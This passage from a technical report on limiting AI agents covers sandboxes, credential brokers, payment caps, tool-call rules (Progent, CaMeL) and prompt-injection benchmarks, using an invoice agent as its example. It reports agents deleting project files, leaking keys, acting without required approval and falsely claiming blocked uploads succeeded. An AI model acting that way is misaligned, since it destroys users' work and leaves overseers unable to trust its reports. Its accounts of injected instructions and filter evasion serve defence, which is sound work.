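The most basic way to limit an agent is to not give it a tool. If the application has no code for deleting emails, a request to delete one has no effect. This works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. An agent that can run arbitrary commands could write its own program to contact the email service.

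Withholding credentials closes that route. Credentials are the passwords and keys that prove to a service that a request is authorised. Without them, the email service or bank will refuse requests from a program the agent wrote itself.

An agent often needs a key to use a service, and the difficulty is letting it use the key without being able to read it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker, a program that runs outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a key. The broker checks that the destination is approved, adds the key and forwards the request. Keeping the key in a secure store does not help if the software then copies it into the agent's environment, where any code the agent writes can read it. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes keys available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts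 work.

A broker prevents the agent from leaking a key but not from misusing the service the key unlocks. If the key allows deletion, the agent can still send a deletion request through the broker. The key should therefore have narrow permissions, such as read-only access.

Withholding a tool from an agent is simple and hard to get around, but it is a coarse limit. An invoice agent needs to make payments, so the finance department can't withhold the payment tool, even though almost every payment the tool could make would be wrong.

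### File and network sandboxes

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network addresses, so they apply to every program the agent starts, including programs it wrote. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex does this on macOS, Linux and Windows.

Codex has three main settings, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes:

| Sandbox mode | What commands can do without approval |
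|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files, but not edit them or use the network |
| Workspace-write | Read files, and edit them inside the project folder and temporary folders |
| Full access | Anything the user's account can do |

Codex recommends workspace-write mode for project folders with a version history and read-only mode for those without one, presumably because nobody could easily restore a file that the agent damaged there. Even in workspace-write mode, the agent can't change the folders that hold the version history and Codex's settings. Otherwise, it might destroy the history needed to undo its work or loosen its own restrictions.

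In Codex, network access is off by default. If the agent tries to download a software package, the operating system blocks the connection and Codex asks for approval to run the command outside the sandbox. A user who often needs downloads can turn the network on, but this alone gives the agent unrestricted network access. A separate setting filters traffic using a list of allowed and forbidden addresses, and a forbidden entry always overrides an allowed one. The filter does not turn the network on, so a deployer who wants filtered access has to enable both settings.

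A newer system, still in beta, allows finer rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that lets the agent edit a whole project but not read files ending in ".env", which often contain passwords. A rule for a specific path overrides one for a broader path, and if two rules are equally specific, "deny" applies. If the computer cannot enforce the chosen rules, Codex does not run the command.

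*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's settings for its own staff. Staff may choose read-only or workspace-write access but not full access, and administrators set this limit centrally so that staff can't override it. The network filter allows OpenAI's own addresses and Microsoft's login page, blocks a site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. Web searches return stored copies of pages instead of live ones, which reduces the chance that the agent reads a newly planted instruction. A few harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, can run outside the sandbox without approval.

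A sandbox confines damage to the files and addresses the agent can access, but does little to protect those. In reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents deleted project files they were allowed to edit and leaked keys that users had shared with the sandbox. Data can also leak through an allowed address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. If the agent writes a harmful script inside the sandbox, a person may later run it outside.

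Sandboxes also do not cover some of the agent's tools. According to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026), the coding agents Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026. But Codex's permission profiles apply to commands on the user's machine, while connected apps, external tool servers and the browser have separate controls. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers only shell commands and that the agent's file tools run outside it. An invoice agent's payment tool would probably be an external service, so a sandbox around the agent's commands would not restrict its payments.

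Legitimate work often needs something outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions had to leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, each would have interrupted the user. They report that frustrated users switch to full access, where the environment enforces no rules. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent then deleted 90% of the project. A limit that is too tight can therefore leave people with less protection than a looser one. Central settings like OpenAI's prevent users from switching the sandbox off, but then someone has to keep the list of exceptions up to date or the work stops.

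### Caps on amount and time

A cap leaves an action available but limits how much of it the agent can do. With a spending cap, for example, the payment software or the bank rejects any request above the limit. The check requires no judgement and works equally well against mistakes and attacks.

A cap on single payments doesn't limit the total. The finance department pays out about €95,000 per working day. With a cap of €20,000 per payment and no other limit, a hijacked agent could send €2 million in a hundred payments. A second cap of €150,000 a day limits the loss to that amount if someone checks the payments every day. If nobody checks between Friday morning and Monday morning, the agent could use up three days' allowance, or €450,000. Allowing payments only on working days reduces this to €150,000.

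Software outside the agent has to keep a running total of payments across all copies of the agent. Otherwise, ten copies could each spend the full allowance. The bank's own transfer limit is a useful second safeguard because it still applies if the department's software has a fault.

Caps are easy to set up, and the department can predict how much disruption a given cap would cause by checking how many of last year's payments it would have stopped. A daily cap of €150,000 is more than one and a half times what an average day needs, but if many invoices fall due at the end of the month, some would have to wait or go to a clerk.

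### Rules on tools and their arguments

A payment of €1,500 may be below every cap and still go to a thief. Preventing this requires limits that depend on the details of the tool call, known as its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for writing and enforcing such limits. The system sits between the agent and its tools and requires no change to the model.

Each Progent rule names a tool, specifies whether to allow or forbid calls to it, and lists conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a pattern of text. When the agent requests a tool call, Progent goes through these steps:

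1. It selects the rules that concern this tool.
2. If the call meets the conditions of a "forbid" rule, Progent blocks it.
3. Otherwise, if the call meets the conditions of an "allow" rule, it goes ahead.
4. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

Progent checks calls against its rules without using an AI model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default, it returns a message explaining why it blocked the call, so the agent can continue the task another way.

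In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, to be posted to the user's own Slack account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The rules allow the agent to read 20 emails and to post to the user on Slack, but they don't cover sending email, so Progent blocks the forwarding. The agent still posts the summary.

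Writing such rules by hand for every task would take longer than many of the tasks. Progent therefore has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent gets more information. In the example, the agent needs the Slack tool only after it has read Alice's email, so the rules must change during the task. But an attacker's email could then cause the model to add a harmful permission.

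Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new rules mathematically. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a set of rules P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. An SMT solver, which is a program that settles whether logical conditions can be true together, checks whether any call is possible under P′ but not under P. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. If there is one, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Lowering a payment cap from €20,000 to €10,000 is a narrowing. Lowering the cap and adding a payee in the same change is an expansion, because the agent could now pay someone it couldn't pay before.

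The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval. An organisation can also set fixed rules that apply to every task, and no task-specific rule can permit what they forbid.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that planted instructions may cause Progent to relax its rules during an update. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone examines the expansions. Progent can also approve all of them automatically. Shi and colleagues used this setting as a worst case in most of their tests, and attacks still succeeded much less often than without Progent.

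Rules on a call's arguments also can't prevent harm from calls that the task requires. If the user asks an agent to buy a printer, an attacker might persuade it to choose a particular brand, and every call would still be legitimate. Because the rules apply to one call at a time, enforcing a daily limit requires a separate counter.

Such rules work best with narrow tools. A rule can check the amount in a payment, but a tool for running commands takes a line of text, and many different lines can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a shell command could get around a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools, and 52 in which a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. Someone who blocks the usual delete command may forget that a line of Python can also delete a file. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't work for agents that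 operate a screen, where the arguments are positions to click. An invoice agent that clicks through an old accounting program would need limits set inside that program.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule based only on the amount treats €1,500 from a forged invoice the same as €1,500 from the company's purchase order. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, records where each value came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with the value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

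CaMeL divides the agent between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the documents. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, specifying which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model extracts facts from the untrusted documents but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

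Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in some chat messages and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes a plan to read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send Bob the meeting time. An attacker who has planted an instruction in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the chat. The attacker can at most get the quarantined model to return a false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from untrusted messages, and a rule can forbid sending anything to such an address.

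Planning before reading has drawbacks. In the Progent example, the user's tasks were in Alice's email, so a plan written without reading the email couldn't include them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, observe that systems that separate privileges this way are hard to keep flexible while running. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design.

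Strict rules about where data comes from can also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. It would stop an invoice agent from paying any invoice, since the invoice that states the amount is itself untrusted. The finance department can solve this by checking the invoice against its own records. The payment software would take the bank account from the supplier file and accept an amount from the invoice only if the purchase order covers it. An attacker could still influence which genuine order the agent pays, but could not introduce a new account or raise the amount above what the order covers.

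CaMeL checks its rules at each tool call, so it can't easily enforce a requirement about the whole task, such as that every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. It may also detect only at the last step of a long task that the plan was never permissible. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to add a check before the plan runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, and a program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The translation assumes that loops could run any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

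### Who writes the rules, and how software enforces them

All the mechanisms above require someone to decide what the agent may do, and people have different preferences. One traveller may want an agent to send passport details to a specialist booking service, while another may never want it to share them. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set their own permissions, and compared them with five commercial agents.

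They classified each proposal by what the user provides, how the software turns this into internal rules, and how it enforces them. Some proposals use more than one approach, so the numbers add up to more than 21:

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of proposals |
|---|---|
| What the user provides | A description in ordinary language (6), a choice from fixed options (5), nothing (5), labels such as "private" and "public" (3), structured rules (2), any program code (1) |
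| How the software derives its rules | It uses the user's rule directly (9), an AI predicts the rule from the request or context (7), an AI translates the user's description (4), a fixed procedure translates it (2), there are no internal rules (1) |
| How the software enforces them | An automatic check without AI (12), an AI judges each action (3), an AI writes new checking code for each request (3), the user decides each case (3), an AI writes the checking code once (1), outside tools do the checking (1), nothing does (1) |

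Three aims recurred across the proposals. Twelve were designed to keep the user's effort low, eleven gave their rules a formal basis that software can analyze, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same decision. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieved all three aims.

The aims conflict. Users find it easiest to state rules in ordinary language, or not to state them at all, but then an AI has to interpret or guess the rules and may get them wrong. Formal rules avoid this but usually require the user to learn a notation or label data. A system can enforce limits deterministically without formal rules by asking the user about each action, but this takes the most effort. PRUDENTIA, one of the two proposals that the survey names as closest, has formal labels and firm enforcement but relies on frequent questions to the user.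 The other, AC4A, accepts ordinary language but doesn't define its formal basis, and it leaves enforcement to outside tools that may use AI.

Michael and Roesner think that a system with all three is achievable, and their own lists suggest that it may be closer than their conclusion implies. A system called FORGE appears under all three aims. Its users write in ordinary language, an AI translates this into formal rules, and the enforcement is deterministic unless the user's rules call on an AI. The survey also cites an earlier version of Progent, which it classifies as a system whose users write the rules themselves. Progent now comes close too, because a language model can draft the rules and a solver checks changes. Neither system can guarantee that the AI understood what the user wanted, so the software could perfectly enforce a rule that permits the wrong payee. The survey also found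 that none of the 21 systems had enforcement code that had been proved correct.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They found that most offered a choice between frequent questions and an AI reviewer that the user could do little to control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent used that browser to reach Gmail, which would have required permission in the chat mode. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had marked that action as needing approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A "needs approval" setting is therefore not always enforced, and a deployer should test it before relying on it.

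### Making actions reversible

Every limit so far requires someone to foresee the harmful action. The alternative is to make the agent's actions reversible. The study by Zhong and colleagues shows how often the damage was permanent. Its 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In 207 of them, the agent did confirmed harm or someone demonstrated an attack. The agent overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Of the cases with enough information about recovery, 40% involved permanent loss.

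These percentages cover only harm that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so they don't measure how often agents damage files in ordinary use. They also show that neither the agent nor the user can be relied on to notice and report harm. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

Ordinary version control protects against only some of the harm an agent can do. It tracks selected files inside a project, but 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project. It also stores its history in a folder that an agent may be able to delete, which is why Codex makes that folder read-only.

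The researchers built a file system called YoloFS that makes changes reversible by default. It combines three techniques:

- **Staging.** When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate place and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees its own version and can continue working. At the end the user reviews all the changes and either commits them, which makes them real, or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.
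- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS records the state of the files and shows the agent which ones changed. A command that looks like a routine clean-up may turn out to have deleted the documentation.
- **Undo.** The agent can return to any earlier snapshot and try something else, without losing the record of what it did in between.

YoloFS lets the agent run an unfamiliar command and then judge its effects, whereas an approval prompt asks the user to predict them. In tests with 11 commands that had hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of the other three, a script for publishing a program deleted the source code, and the agent considered this normal. The original files were safe because YoloFS had staged the deletion without applying it to them, but a user who committed the changes without reading them would have lost the code.

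Restoring files can't undo a leak, such as when an agent has read a password and sent it to someone. YoloFS therefore also has rules for reading sensitive files. If no rule settles whether to allow an operation, YoloFS holds it until the user decides, and refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time.

A deployer can stage payments and emails too, as with the overnight hold on the invoice agent's payments. Related actions have to wait together, because if the agent notifies a supplier immediately and a clerk cancels the payment overnight, the supplier has received a false message that nobody can take back.

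### Limits for the invoice agent

The finance department can now write the agent's limits. The agent gets tools to read invoices, purchase orders and the supplier file, a tool to pay suppliers and a tool to notify them. The payment tool takes a supplier number, an order number, an amount and a currency. It has no field for a bank account, because the payment software looks that up in the supplier file. The agent therefore cannot follow an instruction on an invoice to pay into a new account.

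In a notation similar to Progent's, the rules for the last two tools are:

```
allow pay_invoice      when supplier in approved_suppliers
                       and currency == "EUR"
                       and 0 < amount and amount <= 20000
allow notify_supplier  when supplier in approved_suppliers
```

The currency condition is necessary because an amount of 20,000 could otherwise be in any currency. The cap matches the largest invoices in the earlier example of a tested range because the department has no evidence about how the agent handles larger ones. Anything without a rule is blocked, so the reading tools need rules too.

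These rules are only part of the protection, and other software enforces the rest:

| Limit | What enforces it | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to change bank details | User rights in the accounting system | Redirecting future payments to an attacker | A clerk makes every change |
| Known payees only, with accounts from the supplier file | The tool rule and the payment software | Paying an invented supplier or an account printed on an invoice | A clerk sets up each new supplier |
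| €20,000 per payment, €150,000 per day, working days only | The tool rule, a counter in the payment software and the bank | Large losses before anyone notices | Clerks handle big invoices, and some payments wait on busy days |
| Payment only up to the unpaid amount on an order | The payment software | Duplicate and inflated payments | Clerks handle bills without an order, such as electricity |
| Network access only to the accounting and payment systems | The sandbox | Sending documents elsewhere | The agent can't look anything up online |
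| Notices in fixed wording, to addresses on file | The notification tool | Leaking data by email, or talking a colleague into an action the agent can't take | The agent can't answer suppliers' questions |
| Payments and notices held until the next morning | The payment and email software | Irreversible mistakes, if a clerk spots them | Suppliers wait up to a day longer, or over a weekend |

The accounting system, as well as the list of tools, has to prevent the agent from changing bank details. If the agent's account could edit the supplier file, a command or a badly designed tool might still replace a supplier's bank details with a thief's. Every later payment to that supplier would then go to the thief and still pass the "known payees" rule.

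A hijacked agent could still do some harm within these limits, such as paying a real supplier for goods that never arrived or paying the wrong one of two open orders. But the money would go to a company the department knows and can ask for a refund, and the total could not exceed €150,000 a day.

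## Testing whether the limits hold

Deployers have to test an agent's limits because a limit that looks correct can still fail. Someone may have mistyped a rule, a tool may offer a way around it, or one control may undo another. Shavit and colleagues left open how best to test the limits.

### A test procedure

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write each limit as a statement that is clearly true or false after a test. "No payment above €20,000 reaches the bank" qualifies, while "the agent is careful with large payments" does not.
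2. For each statement, build a pair of cases that differ only in the detail the limit depends on. A payment of €20,000.00 should go through, and one of €20,000.01 should not.
3. Send the forbidden requests straight to the limit, without the AI model. Then run the complete agent on the same cases.
4. Count what actually happened, such as payments arriving at a test bank, rather than what the agent proposed.
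5. Report the share of forbidden actions that the limits stopped beside the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed.

The permitted case in each pair shows when a rule is too strict. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that had to upload a short status report. In some runs, a planted instruction told it to include a secret. One rule, which allowed only four exact texts, stopped both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent wrote its line breaks in a form the rule didn't allow. When the researchers changed the rule to accept several forms of line break, both legitimate uploads went through and both attacks still failed. If they had tested only forbidden cases, both versions of the rule would have had the same perfect score.

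The permitted case also helps testers spot a broken test. If the test bank is offline, no forbidden payment will arrive even if the limit has failed, but the permitted payment will be missing too.

Sending requests directly to the limit matters because the model may never attempt the forbidden action. In some of Singh and Srinivasa's cases the attack failed without any defence, so the lack of harm didn't show that the controls worked. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids most of this problem by simulating a fully compromised model that makes the attacker's tool calls. The finance department can do the same with a short program that calls the payment tool. The department still needs to run the complete agent, because it may find a route that the testers didn't think of.

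An agent's own account is an unreliable record of what happened. After each of the four refused uploads, Singh and Srinivasa's agent reported that it had published the report, although nothing had reached the receiving server. Automatic checks on the final state of a system can also miss violations. An audit in *The Same Zero* (2026) found 11 attacks that a standard benchmark's official checks had missed. In some *Bounded Agents* cases, the software carried out the attacker's tool call, but the checker did not count it because the call lacked the data needed to do harm. Testers should therefore record both the calls that the software carried out and their effects.

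Testers should also count invalid runs separately. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, faults in an AI reviewer made 12 of 80 runs invalid. For one combination of controls, none of the nine valid attack runs did harm, but three more were invalid, so the true result could be anywhere from 0 to 3 harmful runs out of 12.

### Why stopping every attack is not enough

A test that counts only blocked violations would give a perfect score to an invoice agent with all its tools switched off, even though that agent could not pay any invoices.

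Real defences can come close to this. *CT0* (2026) tested a guard that blocks fixed patterns of text. The guard stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the guard. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger experiment, a sandbox with no network access reduced harmful runs from 12 out of 36 to none. However, 12 of the 24 legitimate tasks needed the network, and the agent failed all 12.

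The researchers then added a component outside the sandbox that forwarded approved requests. The agent now completed all 24 legitimate tasks, but 4 of the 36 attack runs caused harm because the component checked each request's destination but not its contents. A deployer who had tested only the sandbox would have missed this, so deployers need to test the controls in the combination they will run.

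### How AgentDojo builds its tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for prompt injection. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has its own tools and invented data, with marked places where an attacker could plant text.

A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The researchers pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which gives 144 pairs. Over all four environments, the number of pairs is

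(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629.

A short program for each task checks the environment to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an AI judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and the share of task-attack pairs in which the attacker succeeds.

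The scores in the 2024 paper are now out of date. At that time, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The researchers designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks.

### Results for Progent, CaMeL and later systems

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, because AgentDojo's tasks favour defences that plan everything in advance. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. AgentDyn's tasks also take twice as many steps on average (7.1 against 3.5), and some of the text the agent reads contains instructions it needs to follow.

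The table gives results for Progent, which applies rules to tool calls, and CaMeL, which tracks where data came from. It also includes a newer system, Kairos (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, *Kairos*, 2026). When its rules can't settle whether to allow an action, Kairos holds the action back, lets the agent carry on provisionally, and has a separate AI model decide before the action becomes irreversible.

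| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

Hempel and colleagues measured the AgentDojo figures with GPT-4.1 as the agent and the Kairos figures on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. The other AgentDyn figures are from Li and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o.

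CaMeL's result on AgentDyn is the clearest case of an agent that is perfectly secure but does nothing useful. CaMeL writes its plan before it reads any documents, so it could not complete any task that required replanning. Progent can revise its rules during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its errors accumulated until it blocked almost every tool the agent needed.

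Singh and Srinivasa quote CaMeL's original score on AgentDojo as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without a defence. Hempel and colleagues later found that CaMeL's completion rate was less than half the rate without a defence. The models and settings differed, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but deployers should no longer rely on the 77% figure.

Progent's security also varies between studies, so a benchmark score describes only one configuration with one model. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when all rule changes were approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

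Hempel and colleagues combine security and usefulness into a single score. If U is the share of tasks completed without an attack and A is the share of attacks that succeed, the score is

U × (1 − A).

A system that blocks everything has no utility (U = 0) and correctly scores zero. But on AgentDojo, an agent with no defence scores higher than CaMeL (43.8% against 37.9%), even though attackers succeed against the undefended agent almost half the time. A finance department would not prefer the undefended agent, so it's better to report utility and security separately.

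Kairos performs best in the table, largely because it doesn't have to refuse every action its rules can't settle. A strict version that refused all such actions halved task completion on AgentDojo to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. Kairos still reduces task completion on AgentDyn, where the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so they test how Kairos makes decisions but not the virtual machine meant to contain the agent.

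Another new system uses only the user's request and other trusted information to decide which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a payee. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *ROPE* that, with this defence, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Several of these researchers also built AgentDyn, so an independent test would be valuable.

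All these benchmarks run without human staff, so they count a blocked legitimate payment as a failure. In the finance department, that payment would go to a clerk. Low completion rates therefore exaggerate the loss for a deployer with staff available, although handling blocked payments still takes the clerk's time.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set overstates protection because its attacks never change, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. A filter can learn to recognise the wording of the test attacks, and Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably been trained on them.

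Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured the difference. They gave a simulated attacker six rounds against each defence, in which it could see only whether an attempt had worked. These are their results on three AgentDojo environments, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
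| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filters text) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filters text) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Results for Progent, CaMeL and ROPE hardly changed. They check what the agent is about to do or where its data came from, so rewording an attack makes little difference.

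Some adaptive figures are lower than the fixed ones because the researchers did not let the attacker reuse an old attack. A real attacker could reuse one, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate, though still a minimum. Ma and colleagues cite other work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and ample resources defeated most text filters more than 90% of the time.

The choice of model can also make a weak defence look effective. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and no defence in place, only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded, so almost any product would appear to work in such a test.

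The banking results are the most relevant to invoices. Without a defence, the agent completed 9 of the 16 banking tasks, and 67.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded. With Progent, it completed 8 tasks, and 10.4% of attacks succeeded. ROPE and CaMeL stopped every attack, and the agent completed 8 tasks with ROPE and 7 with CaMeL. Strict limits reduced task completion much less here than on AgentDyn, probably because paying a bill follows a predictable sequence. An invoice agent's work is similarly predictable.

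A deployer's fixed tests are still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken a limit. To learn how well the limits hold up against an attacker, the deployer needs someone who knows the limits to keep looking for new ways past them.

### Testing a sandbox without risking a real breach

Testing a sandbox means giving an agent the chance to escape. Shavit and colleagues asked how to do this without risking a real escape, perhaps even from a larger test environment around the sandbox. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents reached outside systems during an evaluation.

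Much of the testing doesn't need an agent. A simple script can try to read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address, and it won't take any unplanned action if it succeeds. This finds ordinary configuration mistakes at almost no risk, but only on the routes the script tries.

Singh and Srinivasa took three precautions that are useful for tests with a real agent. They ran every configuration inside an outer container, so an agent that got past the inner limits would still be in a test environment. They generated new dummy secrets for each run, so a leaked secret was worthless and could be traced to its run. They also ran their own receiving servers, one approved and one forbidden, and a separate observer compared the files before and after each run without relying on the controls' logs.

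The monitor has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could alter the record. Hempel and colleagues run theirs on the host computer, outside the virtual machine that contains the agent. Every file change and network request has to pass through it, including those from programs the agent wrote. This adds about two milliseconds per operation, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes to respond.

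These precautions don't fully answer the white paper's question, because both studies assume that the outer layer holds. Singh and Srinivasa exclude attacks on the core of the operating system, and Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine. That assumption is in doubt for a very capable agent. A deployer can limit the possible damage by using a separate computer with no real credentials and no connection to the company's network, and by stopping the test as soon as the agent gets past the inner sandbox. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent still needs at least an outside connection to those servers.

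### Five test cases for the invoice agent

The finance department can run these tests in a copy of its systems, with a test bank and a clock that testers can move past the overnight hold:

| Statement to check | Should work | Should fail | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds €20,000 | A payment of €20,000.00 | A payment of €20,000.01 | The test bank receives only the €20,000.00 |
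| Payments for one day total at most €150,000 | After €140,000 of payments, one copy of the agent requests €10,000 | From the same starting point, two copies request €10,000 each at the same moment | The day's total is exactly €150,000 in both cases |
| The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details | The agent's login reads a supplier's record | The same login tries to overwrite the account number | The record is readable, and the supplier file is identical before and after |
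| Payments never exceed the unpaid amount on an order | An invoice for €1,250 on an order of €1,250 | The same invoice again | The test bank shows exactly one payment of €1,250 |
| The agent can reach only the accounting and payment systems | A program in the sandbox requests an order from the accounting system | The program sends a dummy password to a server that the testers run | The order arrives, and the testers' server receives nothing |

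Each payment should satisfy every limit except the one under test. If the payment of €20,000.01 goes to an unapproved supplier, the supplier rule will stop it, and the testers will learn nothing about the cap. Where two systems enforce the same limit, as the payment software and the bank do for the daily total, the testers should check each one with the other switched off. Otherwise, a working system could hide a fault in the other.

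Any forbidden payment that gets through is a fault to fix, however many others the limits stopped. For legitimate invoices, the useful measure is how much the limits reduce the percentage that the agent completes. If it completes 290 of 300 with the limits off and 270 with them on, clerks have to handle 20 more, or about 67 in a month of 1,000 invoices. At five minutes each, that adds between five and six hours of work, which the department can weigh against the losses the limits prevent.

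## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Limits block actions that an agent should never take. The agent still needs other actions for its work that it sometimes gets wrong, such as paying an invoice. For each of these, the deployer must decide whether the agent may act alone or needs a person's approval first.

Requiring approval delays every action it covers, including the correct ones, and prevents only the mistakes that the reviewer notices. Shavit and colleagues left open how to decide which actions need approval, and how that decision should depend on the agent's measured reliability. Meanwhile, organisations have adopted rules of thumb.

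### The criteria in use

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, such as a final decision in healthcare; irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data; atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median; and actions that exceed a limit the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount.

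Products and research use more specific criteria, and each has a weakness:

| Criterion | An action it catches | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Permanently deleting a record | Most emails are irreversible and harmless |
| Size of harm | Deciding on a patient's treatment | Someone has to estimate the harm in advance |
| Effects on other people | Cancelling a job on a shared computer | Nearly every message affects someone |
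| Money | Buying an airport lounge pass | A harmful action may cost nothing to carry out |
| Private data | Reading bank transactions | Reading may do no damage unless the data goes elsewhere |
| Credentials | Entering a password | Routine work may need many logins a day |
| Vagueness of the request | Deleting files after the user wrote "tidy up" | The tool call looks the same as one the user wanted |

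Irreversibility is a poor criterion on its own. IMDA counts payments and sent messages as irreversible, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would mean a person had to approve 2,000 of the invoice agent's actions every month. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, therefore combine irreversibility with the size of the harm. A payment notice can't be taken back once a supplier has read it, but a wrong one does little damage, so the agent can send it without approval. Huang and Zhou warn that a classification with too few categories blocks safe actions, while one with too many is hard to maintain.

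Effects on other people deserve separate attention because a user can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. A user can choose to risk an agent deleting their own files, but if the agent cancels a colleague's computing job, the colleague bears a loss without having accepted the risk.

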